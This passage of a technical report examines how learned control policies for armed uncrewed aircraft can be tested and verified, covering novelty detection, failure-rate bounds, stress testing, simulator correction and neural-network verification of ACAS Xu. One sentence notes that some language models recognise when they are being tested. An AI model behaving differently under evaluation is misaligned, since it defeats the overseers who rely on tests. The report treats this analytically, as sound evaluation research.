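These are good scores, but BAE is reporting on its own product, and the conditions came from the same simulator that produced the training images. Planer and Sierchio give no score for a condition that was absent from the training images, such as smoke. The network also only estimated distances, so the results are little evidence of how well the outcome of a fight can be forecast.

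SAIL-ON arranged a more independent test using Monopoly, with evaluators that DARPA funded separately. The evaluators changed the rules or the board at some point in a series of 100 games without telling the competing teams what to expect. An agent got credit for reporting the change only if it had raised no false alarm beforehand. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures. It won 76 per cent of games before any change.

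| What changed | Level | Detected | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | Easy | 40% | 71% |
| | Medium | 47% | 65% |
| | Hard | 48% | 29% |
| Values such as rents | Easy | 90% | 70% |
| | Medium | 90% | 94% |
| | Hard | 75% | 62% |
| Layout and grouping of properties | Easy | 52% | 75% |
| | Medium | 32% | 78% |
| | Hard | 32% | 82% |

The agent was much better at detecting changed values than new classes of thing. It compared the game with a list of expected rents and dice results, and such a list has no entry for something nobody thought of. With hard new classes, its win rate fell to 29 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent that an average player would get at a table of four.

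Detection was barely related to performance, so a score for detecting novelty can't replace a score for coping with it. The agent missed two-thirds of the harder layout changes and still won more games than before. On the hard new classes, it detected twice as many changes as its best competitor (48 per cent against 24) but won fewer games (29 per cent against 43).

This agent was a planner with a programmed formula for judging positions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would need retraining after even a simple change in rents, though that may not be true if the rents had already varied in training. Still, the test is no evidence that a trained policy would have detected more. Later SAIL-ON work introduced novelty into a high-fidelity simulation, but Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues also used planners in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent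 Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*.

Some researchers want systems to improve through surprises. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, call this being antifragile and compare it to the immune system. The idea is attractive for a vehicle whose enemy keeps changing tactics, but a vehicle that learns during an operation no longer runs the policy its developers tested.

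### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good novelty detector produces mostly false alarms when new situations are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are new, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 situations, 100 are new and the detector catches 90. The other 9,900 are familiar, and it raises a false alarm in 495 of them. The share of its alarms that are correct is

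$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}=\frac{90}{585}\approx15\%$$

If the vehicle returns to base at every alarm, it abandons more than five missions needlessly for each one it was right to abandon. An operator who gets the alarms instead may soon learn to ignore them. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Developers can usually lower that rate by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector then misses more new situations.

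The longer an operation lasts, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If the detector makes one judgement per second, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a minute is about 95 per cent. The real figure would be lower because successive images are similar, but a developer still has to measure false alarms per flight as well as per image.

The detector's silence is more informative in this example, because only 10 of the 9,415 situations in which it stays silent are new, or about one in a thousand. But that figure assumes that 1 per cent of all situations are new. In the first week of a war against an unfamiliar enemy, 30 per cent might be. The same detector's alarms would then be right 89 per cent of the time, and about one silence in 23 would hide something new. Nobody can know beforehand what share of situations will be new, so the reliability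 of an alarm or a silence can't be stated exactly.

The 90 per cent is also uncertain, because developers can measure it only on new situations they have thought of. An enemy with a copy of the detector could search for situations it misses, as Wang and colleagues searched for positions that KataGo misjudged.

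## How much can testing show before deployment?

Tests can show that a learned policy rarely fails in the conditions testers chose. Showing that it almost never fails takes more real-world trials than anyone can run, and even a long record without failures may not predict how the policy will perform against an enemy who has studied it. Simulation helps a great deal with finding failures, but much less with proving that none remain.

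### What makes a tactic good

Before counting failures, testers have to decide what a good tactic is. It should be effective, safe for friendly forces and lawful. It should also stay within the commander's intent, meaning the purpose that the commander wants the operation to serve, and be predictable enough for teammates to work alongside it. A program can score parts of each criterion:

| Criterion | What a program can score | What people have to judge |
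|---|---|---|
| Effective | Hits, losses, fuel and missiles used | Whether the simulated enemy fought realistically |
| Safe for friendly forces | Separation, altitude, friendly units in the line of fire | Which risks are worth taking |
| Lawful | Entering a forbidden area, firing at a listed protected site | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage |
| Within the commander's intent | Leaving the assigned area, attacking unassigned targets | Whether the tactic serves the purpose of the mission |
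| Predictable to teammates | How often pilots correctly guess the next manoeuvre | Whether the remaining surprises are dangerous |

Effectiveness is the easiest to score, and adherence to the commander's intent is probably the hardest. Suppose a commander sends uncrewed fighters to protect a tanker aircraft. A policy that chases a retreating enemy for 100 km and shoots it down scores a kill but leaves the tanker undefended. Engineers can add a penalty for straying from the tanker, but the policy may then hold back when a chase is the only way to save it.

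Testers need an experiment with people to measure how predictable an aircraft's tactics are. They can stop a recording halfway through a manoeuvre, ask pilots what the aircraft will do next, and count the correct answers. A high score isn't always desirable, because a tactic that surprises the enemy is often hard for a wingman to predict too.

Adding the scores on the five criteria into one total would be a mistake, because enough extra kills could then offset an unlawful attack, just as one kill could offset ten breaches of separation in the invented reward in section 2. It is safer to set a minimum for each criterion and count any shortfall as a failure.

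### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails in a share *p* of fights. The chance that it gets through *n* independent fights without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of a failure-free record of that length would be less than 5 per cent.

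Lockheed's eight HAVE HEAT flights, for example, produced 27 reported intercepts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 10.5 per cent. Intercepts on the same flight probably had much the same weather and the same target pilot. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the record is closer to eight independent trials, and the bound rises to 31 per cent.

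Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. A good policy can fail the 2,995-trial test by bad luck, since one with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the kind of failure. If 500 aircraft each flew 100 missions a year (the number of missions is invented), that rate would mean about 50 failures a year. An air force could probably tolerate 50 missed intercepts, but not 50 attacks on its own aircraft.

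### Why more testing doesn't reach aviation standards

Civil aviation expects very low failure rates from software that lives depend on. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined whether testing could confirm such rates. It used a common requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Observing a single failure would therefore take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

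Engineers usually fix each fault and test again, and a reliability growth model extrapolates from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after engineers removed the first fault to 0.0008 after they removed the sixth. Even if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

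Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that testers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims. In a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, he adds that a system might reach the required reliability even if no one can confirm it in an acceptable time.

An armed vehicle can acceptably lose more than one fight in a billion, and commanders can learn something useful about its win rate from a few hundred trials. But the aviation figures are relevant to rare, catastrophic failures such as attacking an airliner, where even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be intolerable.

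### An enemy is not a random draw

The bound of 3/*n* is valid only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations that the vehicle will meet in use. These assumptions are reasonable for gusts, bird strikes and engine faults, but poor for enemies, who learn from previous fights and choose the next one.

Suppose a policy wins all 3,000 test fights against a mixture of twenty kinds of opponent. The bound on its failure rate against that mixture is 0.1 per cent. If enemy pilots then find a trick like the ring attack on KataGo, the policy's failure rate against them could approach 100 per cent, although the bound would still hold for the original mixture.

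A bound on the failure rate against fixed opponents is a useful minimum standard for combat, because a policy that loses to them is unlikely to do better against opponents that adapt. Testers should report the bound with the opponents used, and separately report how hard anyone tried to defeat the policy on purpose.

A test can also mislead if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Some large language models can recognise when they are being tested, but no comparable finding is publicly known for policies that control vehicles.

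### Making simulated tests go further

Simulated fights are easy to run in large numbers, but ten factors such as altitude, weather and number of enemies, with four settings each, give 1,048,576 combinations. Scenario coverage spreads the tests systematically across these combinations. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, which exposes any failure that a single pair always causes. These runs may miss a failure that needs three or four particular settings together.

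Running many scenarios shows little if most of them are effectively the same. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises one evaluation in which only 4 scenarios were distinct and another 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect the car's driving. A test of an armed aircraft could likewise include many fights that differ only in terrain colour.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality, then corrects for it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the data link drops in one fight in 1,000, and that the policy fails in a fifth of those fights and no others. Its true failure rate is 0.02 per cent, so 10,000 ordinary runs would produce only about two failures. If testers cut the link in half of the runs, they get about 1,000. They have made the situation 500 times too common, so each failure counts for only 0.002:

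$$\frac{1{,}000\times0.002}{10{,}000}=0.0002$$

In general,

$$p_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf 1[x\text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where *x* is a scenario, *p*(*x*) is how likely it is in reality and *q*(*x*) is how often the testers run it. In the example, the estimate is typically wrong by about 3 per cent of its value, compared with about 70 per cent for ordinary runs.

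The 2025 review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* recommends the method for estimating rare failures. But testers have to know the probability distribution *p*(*x*), which an enemy can change by using jammers.

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. If one flight in ten brings two aircraft within 500 metres, one in ten of those brings them within 100 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate each step with a few hundred runs by starting from the runs that reached the previous step. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners who test self-driving cars reported that they already use similar techniques but are limited in large part by the number of variables.

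### Training a search to find failures

Adaptive stress testing finds failures by trial and error. It treats the tested system as a black box and trains a search to control things around it, such as the wind or other aircraft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and instructs them to climb or descend. In outline, the search tries to maximise

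$$R_E\,\mathbf 1[\text{failure}]-d\,\mathbf 1[\text{no failure}]+\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

Here *R*ₑ is a bonus for causing a failure. If there is no failure, the score falls by *d*, the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so near misses score higher than wide ones and guide the search towards a failure. The last term adds up the log probability of each disturbance *x*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ. It steers the search towards likely failures and away from improbable ones, such as one pilot diving into the other.

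In this study, a failure meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction from ACAS X. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

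Those percentages measure how well the search works, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search chose awkward pilot behaviour. In a separate set of about 6 million simulated encounters, a later ACAS X prototype allowed a near-collision in only about 1 of every 5,700 encounters.

The individual failures were more useful to the designers than the counts. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, so the instruction was wrong by the time they obeyed it. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages led the system to give all three the same instruction, and they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this fault and was working on it.

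Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) also had success with adaptive stress testing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, they reported that it found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. But the search can waste effort, because it tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to keep finding the same kinds of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, and found a wider variety of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search.

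A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or whether the search had missed a failure.

The probability term makes sense for weather and sensor noise, but in combat it would also steer the search away from unusual enemy behaviour, which an enemy might try. Testers could leave the enemy's choices out of the term, so that the search looks for the most likely weather and the most damaging opponent. The method would then resemble the attacks on KataGo.

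### The simulator needs its own tests

All these methods find failures of the policy in the simulator. Lee and colleagues simulated sensors without noise and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so their search couldn't find a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the instruction.

A billion clean flights in Saab's new computing centre might look like an answer to Butler and Finelli, but the resulting bound of 3 failures in a billion would apply only to simulated flights. For real ones,

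$$P(\text{real failure})\le P(\text{simulated failure})+P(\text{real failure where the simulator shows none})$$

To estimate the last term, the share of flights with a real failure that the simulator missed, testers have to fly the same scenarios in simulation and in the real aircraft. If they fly 300 and see no such failure, the upper bound on that share is about 1 per cent. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then also about 1 per cent, no lower than 300 real flights without a failure would have supported without any simulation. Engineers can argue for a lower figure only if they have other reasons to trust the simulator, such as measurements of the aircraft's lift across its full range of speeds.

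Pairing real and simulated trials does save some flying. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a method called SureSim, which uses a few pairs to correct a large number of simulated runs. The basic estimate is

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where *f* is the simulated result, *y* is the real result, *N* is the number of simulated runs and *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 44 times in simulation (88 per cent) and 38 times in reality (76 per cent). The simulator is 12 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 78 per cent.

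If the simulated and real results disagree in eight of those 50 pairs, the estimate is about as precise as one from 63 real trials alone, so about a fifth fewer real trials are needed. In its tests on robot policies, SureSim reduced the number slightly more, by over 20–25 per cent for a similar level of certainty. This helps when each trial needs a fighter jet, but it doesn't replace a large flight programme.

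Averages can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises anyone making a safety claim to check the simulator on extreme cases. In its example of seven real and seven simulated delays, the medians are almost the same, at 14 and 15, but the longest real delay is 50 and the longest simulated one is 32. A policy that loses control whenever a delay exceeds 40 would fail in one of the seven real cases but in none of the simulated ones.

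### How to judge an unfamiliar tactic

Suppose a policy has started to win simulated dogfights in a way that nobody taught it. When an enemy closes in from behind, it slows almost to stalling speed, the enemy overshoots, and it wins 90 per cent of the time (all the figures for this tactic are invented). Testers could judge it as follows:

1. Reproduce it. They rerun the fight with the same starting position, random numbers and type of processor, since a different processor can change the result. Then they change the random numbers. If the aircraft slows down in 95 reruns out of 100, this is a tactic. If it does so in one, it was probably an accident.
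2. Vary the conditions. They change the altitude, fuel and enemy speed, first one at a time and then together. The tactic may win 90 per cent of fights at 15,000 feet but only 40 per cent at 3,000 feet, where there's little room to recover from a stall. It is especially important to find out whether the policy stops using the tactic where it stops working.
3. Test whether it depends on a simulator error. They raise the simulated stalling speed by 5 per cent. If the win rate drops from 90 to 30 per cent, the tactic depends on a number that engineers need to measure in flight. They should also try it in a second simulator, and a test pilot can fly the manoeuvre in a real aircraft with no enemy present.
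4. Have experts judge it. Pilots, lawyers and commanders watch recordings, ideally mixed with recordings of human pilots so that they don't know which is which. They assess what a program can't score, such as whether the tactic serves the mission. A tactic isn't bad merely because it is strange, and the turn that surprised the Have Remy crew may have been a good one.
5. Train an opponent against it. They freeze the policy and train several new opponents solely to beat it. The report should include how long the opponents trained and how often they won. "No opponent won more than 10 per cent of fights after 20 million steps" is a claim that others can check, whereas "the tactic is robust" is not.
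6. Retest after every change to the policy, sensors, weapons or airframe.

The early steps are cheap and will probably eliminate many tactics before anyone has to pay for a test flight. If a tactic passes only in some conditions, developers can restrict the vehicle to those conditions or retrain the policy, but retraining also affects the evidence about the policy's other behavior.

### Retraining makes old evidence weaker

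Developers often retrain a policy between flights, as Shield AI did after pilots complained about closing speeds. This is a sensible way to improve the policy, but it means that every earlier flight tested a different version.

Suppose the 27 clean trials had used three versions, nine trials each. The latest version's nine trials would give an upper bound of 28 per cent on its failure rate. Testers can reasonably count the earlier trials to some extent if little has changed, but no formula determines how much. Retraining can change all the policy's weights at once, and it can damage skills the policy already had, as it did with the simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained.

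Testing the old and new versions together can find such losses. Lee and colleagues extended their method to run two systems side by side, rewarding the search for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A second search, for the reverse case, found 39 that happened only with TCAS. ACAS X was safer overall, but it gave its warnings later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. A retrained combat policy could likewise win more fights than the old version and still lose some that the old version would have won.

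Software that searches for failures also needs retraining when the system it tests changes. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a search to steer two simulated ships into the path of a third, which had a collision-avoidance system. The search caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the system so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard, the same search caused collisions in only 19. After further training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55 of 100, so the earlier result could have made the new version seem much safer than it was.

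Much of the apparent improvement arose because the tester was still searching for the old version's weaknesses. The search had trained on the same 100 situations, so its success rate could well be lower in others. Each training run also took about five days on 64 processor cores, which would make it hard to repeat the test for an aircraft that gets new software every week.

Developers should keep a fixed set of past failures and rerun it after each change, which takes far fewer resources. But if they also train on that set, the policy may learn to handle those cases and still fail on similar ones, as the Go program KataGo did with ring-shaped groups of stones. Independent testers therefore need some scenarios that the developers never see.

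### What military testers usually assume

In August 2026, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, most of them American, British or from NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind those practices. Their subject is command systems in which AI agents plan, search for information and delegate tasks to one another, and they exclude classical machine learning. The review therefore doesn't directly assess policies that fly or steer a vehicle, but its list is still a useful check on them. For a policy that developers freeze before deployment, the assumptions hold up unevenly:

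| Assumption | Does it hold for a frozen vehicle policy? |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and test an example of each | Doubtful, since similar situations can lead to different manoeuvres |
| Testers know the kinds of input in advance | Mostly, though the enemy influences what the sensors pick up |
| The connected equipment and services stay the same | Yes, until somebody adds a sensor or another type of aircraft |
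| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Often in a simulator, but not against an enemy who adapts |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | No, because enemy tactics can change while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Yes, although the policy may have learned a different goal from the intended one |
| Tested parts behave the same way when combined | Doubtful when several vehicles interact |
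| A human supervisor can understand the system and step in | Doubtful in a dogfight with fifty decisions a second |

Richard and colleagues argue that all eight assumptions become weaker for AI agents. An agent with a memory, for example, can change from week to week without a software update, so nothing prompts a retest. A frozen policy without a memory avoids that problem.

The researchers inferred these weaknesses from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. They didn't measure them in experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of them.

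They conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, but could support narrower ones as the methods mature. They also propose setting conditions under which evidence expires. For an armed aircraft, a narrow claim might be that one software version beats thirty named opponent programs in at least 95 per cent of fights, in clear air above 5,000 feet. The evidence for it could expire when the developers retrain the policy or the enemy introduces a new missile. The people who apply official test rules would have to decide whether a claim that narrow is enough to put the aircraft into service.

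## What can be proved about a learned policy, or read from inside it?

Engineers can prove that a neural network obeys a simple rule for every input in a chosen region, which testing can't do. Proofs about a whole flight are much harder because they also depend on a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. Other methods are meant to explain what a policy is doing, but a convincing explanation can still predict the next manoeuvre badly.

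### Properties and counterexamples

Formal verification starts with a property, which links a condition on the inputs to a condition on the outputs. An example for a collision-avoidance network is "if another aircraft is directly ahead, never output 'clear of conflict'". For a network *N*, a region of inputs *X* and a set of permitted outputs *Y*, the property is

$$\forall x\in X:\; N(x)\in Y$$

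where ∀ means "for every". A program called a verifier searches for an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. If it finds one, engineers have a counterexample that they can run and study. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. The verifier can also run out of time, which settles nothing.

### A proof by hand

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), artificial neurons that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Here is a network with two of them and two inputs between 0 and 1:

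$$N(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each neuron separately. Since *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* both lie between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. The calculation doesn't account for both neurons using the same *a* and *b*, so it allows *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* to equal 1 at the same time.

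Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

- If *a* ≥ *b*, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1.
- If *a* < *b*, the first ReLU gives 0 and the output is *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. A stricter property, that the output never exceeds 0.9, fails when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so its maximum is easy to find. Exact proofs take a lot of computation because of the number of cases.

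A cheaper approach is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, and therefore

$$N(a,b)\le\frac{a-b+1}{2}+\frac{b-a+1}{2}=1$$

This proves the property without any splitting, because *a* and *b* cancel out. But the line is often well above the true value. When *a* and *b* are equal, the line gives 1 but the real output is 0. In a network with many layers these errors build up, so the verifier has to split some neurons. The best current verifiers combine the two methods.

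### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, was the first realistic aircraft system on which verification worked. It looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft electronics have limited memory. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

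The developers of ACAS Xu had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that such testing can't rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points, and they built a verifier that could. It gives every neuron a trial value, allowing some to break the ReLU rule, and then repairs those one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

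| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
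| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

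Checking the first property took 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network.

The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice and may therefore continue a turn when the other aircraft is already far away.

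### How far verifiers have come

Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual competition still uses the ACAS Xu problems. Each tool gets 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems, whereas the original run times ranged from seconds to days. α,β-CROWN won the main part of the competition, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. Many of the problems were fairly easy, since a deliberately minimal tool solved 1,551.

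The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. But a proof about a large network may cover very little. In most of the image problems, the task is to determine whether a tiny change to one particular picture could change the network's answer. In one set, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is almost irrelevant to a drone that has to recognise a truck from any direction.

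Control problems cover more of what a vehicle might do, but the vehicles are simple. In one set, the task is to determine whether a network keeps a system safe in every state within fixed limits. Those systems have two to six variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights. A single extra input to one of Lockheed's AlphaDogfight specialists adds more weights than any of these networks has.

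Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained this way, labelled 57 per cent of its test pictures correctly. For only 35 per cent could the verifier prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if the picture changed slightly. A combat policy trained this way might be easier to prove safe but lose more fights.

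Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce proofs that another program can check.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but an aircraft's computer rounds numbers. Lockheed's team found with its dogfighting networks that even tiny rounding differences can matter, so a proof that holds only by a small margin might not hold on the real aircraft. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

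### From one decision to a whole flight

Proving that a network always advises a strong right turn in some situation doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, since the turn may come too late. To prove something about a flight, engineers need a model *f* of how the vehicle moves. They start with the set *R*₀ of all states in which the flight could begin and calculate the set of states it could be in after each decision:

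$$R_{t+1}=\{\,f(x,\pi(x)) : x\in R_t\,\}$$

Here π is the policy and *x* is a state. If none of these reachable sets contains a crash, the policy is safe for the period calculated. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers use simpler, slightly larger ones. A proof that uses the larger sets is still valid because they include everything the vehicle could do, but the extra states can accumulate with every step.

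Suppose an aircraft is up to 10 metres above or below its intended altitude, and at each step the policy corrects half of the error. After ten steps the error is at most a centimetre. A verifier that treats the error and the correction as independent would allow for a correction of up to 5 metres in the wrong direction. This is the same mistake that gave an upper limit of 2 in the hand-worked example. The verifier's bound on the error would grow to 15 metres after one step and 577 metres after ten, so it could not rule out a crash even though the policy is safe.

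Better verifiers track how the quantities are related, but they can't do so exactly for complicated dynamics over the thousands of steps in a dogfight.

The proof also holds only for the vehicle as modelled. The Dutch interceptor's simulator had faulty turning physics, so even a flawless proof based on it would not have applied to the real aircraft.

In combat, the model must also include the enemy. To prove that the vehicle respects a limit such as a minimum altitude, engineers could in principle let the modelled enemy do anything its aircraft can do. Unless the enemy shoots the vehicle down, it can affect the vehicle's altitude only through what the policy observes. Engineers usually can't prove that the policy wins against every enemy manoeuvre, because in most fights that isn't true.

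### Controlling the airspeed of a simulated F-16

Because full proofs are so difficult, researchers also look for weaker guarantees. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a policy to set the throttle of a simulated F-16 so that the aircraft reaches a target airspeed. They wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time:

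$$\mathbf G_{[T-W,\,T]}\left(\frac{|V_t-V^*|}{V^*}\le\tau\right)$$

**G** means "always during this interval", *V*ₜ is the airspeed at time *t* and *V*\* is the target. In the basic version, the flight lasts *T* = 60 seconds, the final period *W* is 10 seconds and the tolerance τ is 5 per cent. With a target of 500 feet per second, the airspeed must stay between 475 and 525 for the last 10 seconds.

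This notation also gives a score for how well a flight meets the requirement. If the largest error in the last ten seconds is 3 per cent, the score is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. A negative score means the flight broke the requirement.

The researchers added a filter that checks each throttle command. It predicts the airspeed over the next six steps, or 0.6 seconds, and uses conformal prediction to put a margin of error around the forecast. It then chooses a throttle setting that keeps the score positive even at the worst end of the margin, if there is one. They compared this with the policy alone and with a simple filter that limits how fast the throttle can change. Each combination flew 20 times:

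| Conditions | Requirement | Policy alone | Simple filter | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Within 5% for 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild disturbance | Within 4% for 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate disturbance | Within 3% for 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong disturbance | Within 2% for 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The strong disturbance combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, noisy and delayed signals, and a sudden change of target. The conformal filter's advantage over the policy alone is hard to attribute to chance. Its advantage over the simple filter is less certain, because a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about one time in eleven if the two filters were equally good. In normal conditions, however, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed with the conformal filter, compared with 2.3 seconds with the policy alone.

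The probabilistic guarantee that Beirami and Islam describe as strong is much weaker than it sounds. They set the permitted error rate at 30 per cent, so the theory guarantees only that the next airspeed will fall within the margin 70 per cent of the time. Even this holds only if conditions are like those of the flights used to set the margin, or if engineers widen the margin enough to cover the change. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the success rate seen in testing, which was 19 out of 20.

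The task was also very limited, since the simulation varied only the airspeed and the engine's response and kept the aircraft straight and level. The study shows that engineers can write a flight requirement as a formula and check it during flight, but the policy had no tactics to verify.

### Guarantees for vehicles that use cameras

A camera image has thousands of pixels, and nobody can write a formula that describes every image of, say, a runway. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for such a formula by measuring how often the vision system is wrong, and by how much.

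They divide the possible states of the vehicle into small tiles. In each tile they collect a few hundred of the vision system's estimates or fewer, and calculate a range for the probability of each size of error. A program called a model checker then assumes the worst probabilities within those ranges and calculates the lowest possible chance that the vehicle completes its task safely. The result is a guarantee inside another guarantee:

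$$P_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\,P_{\text{run}}(\text{safe})\ge 1-\beta\,\Bigr]\ge 1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, for example, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of runs are safe. The model checker proves a result about the model, but the claim about the vehicle is statistical because the model comes from samples. The method assumes that the samples are independent, that the control policy and the vehicle's dynamics are known exactly, and that the environment stays the same.

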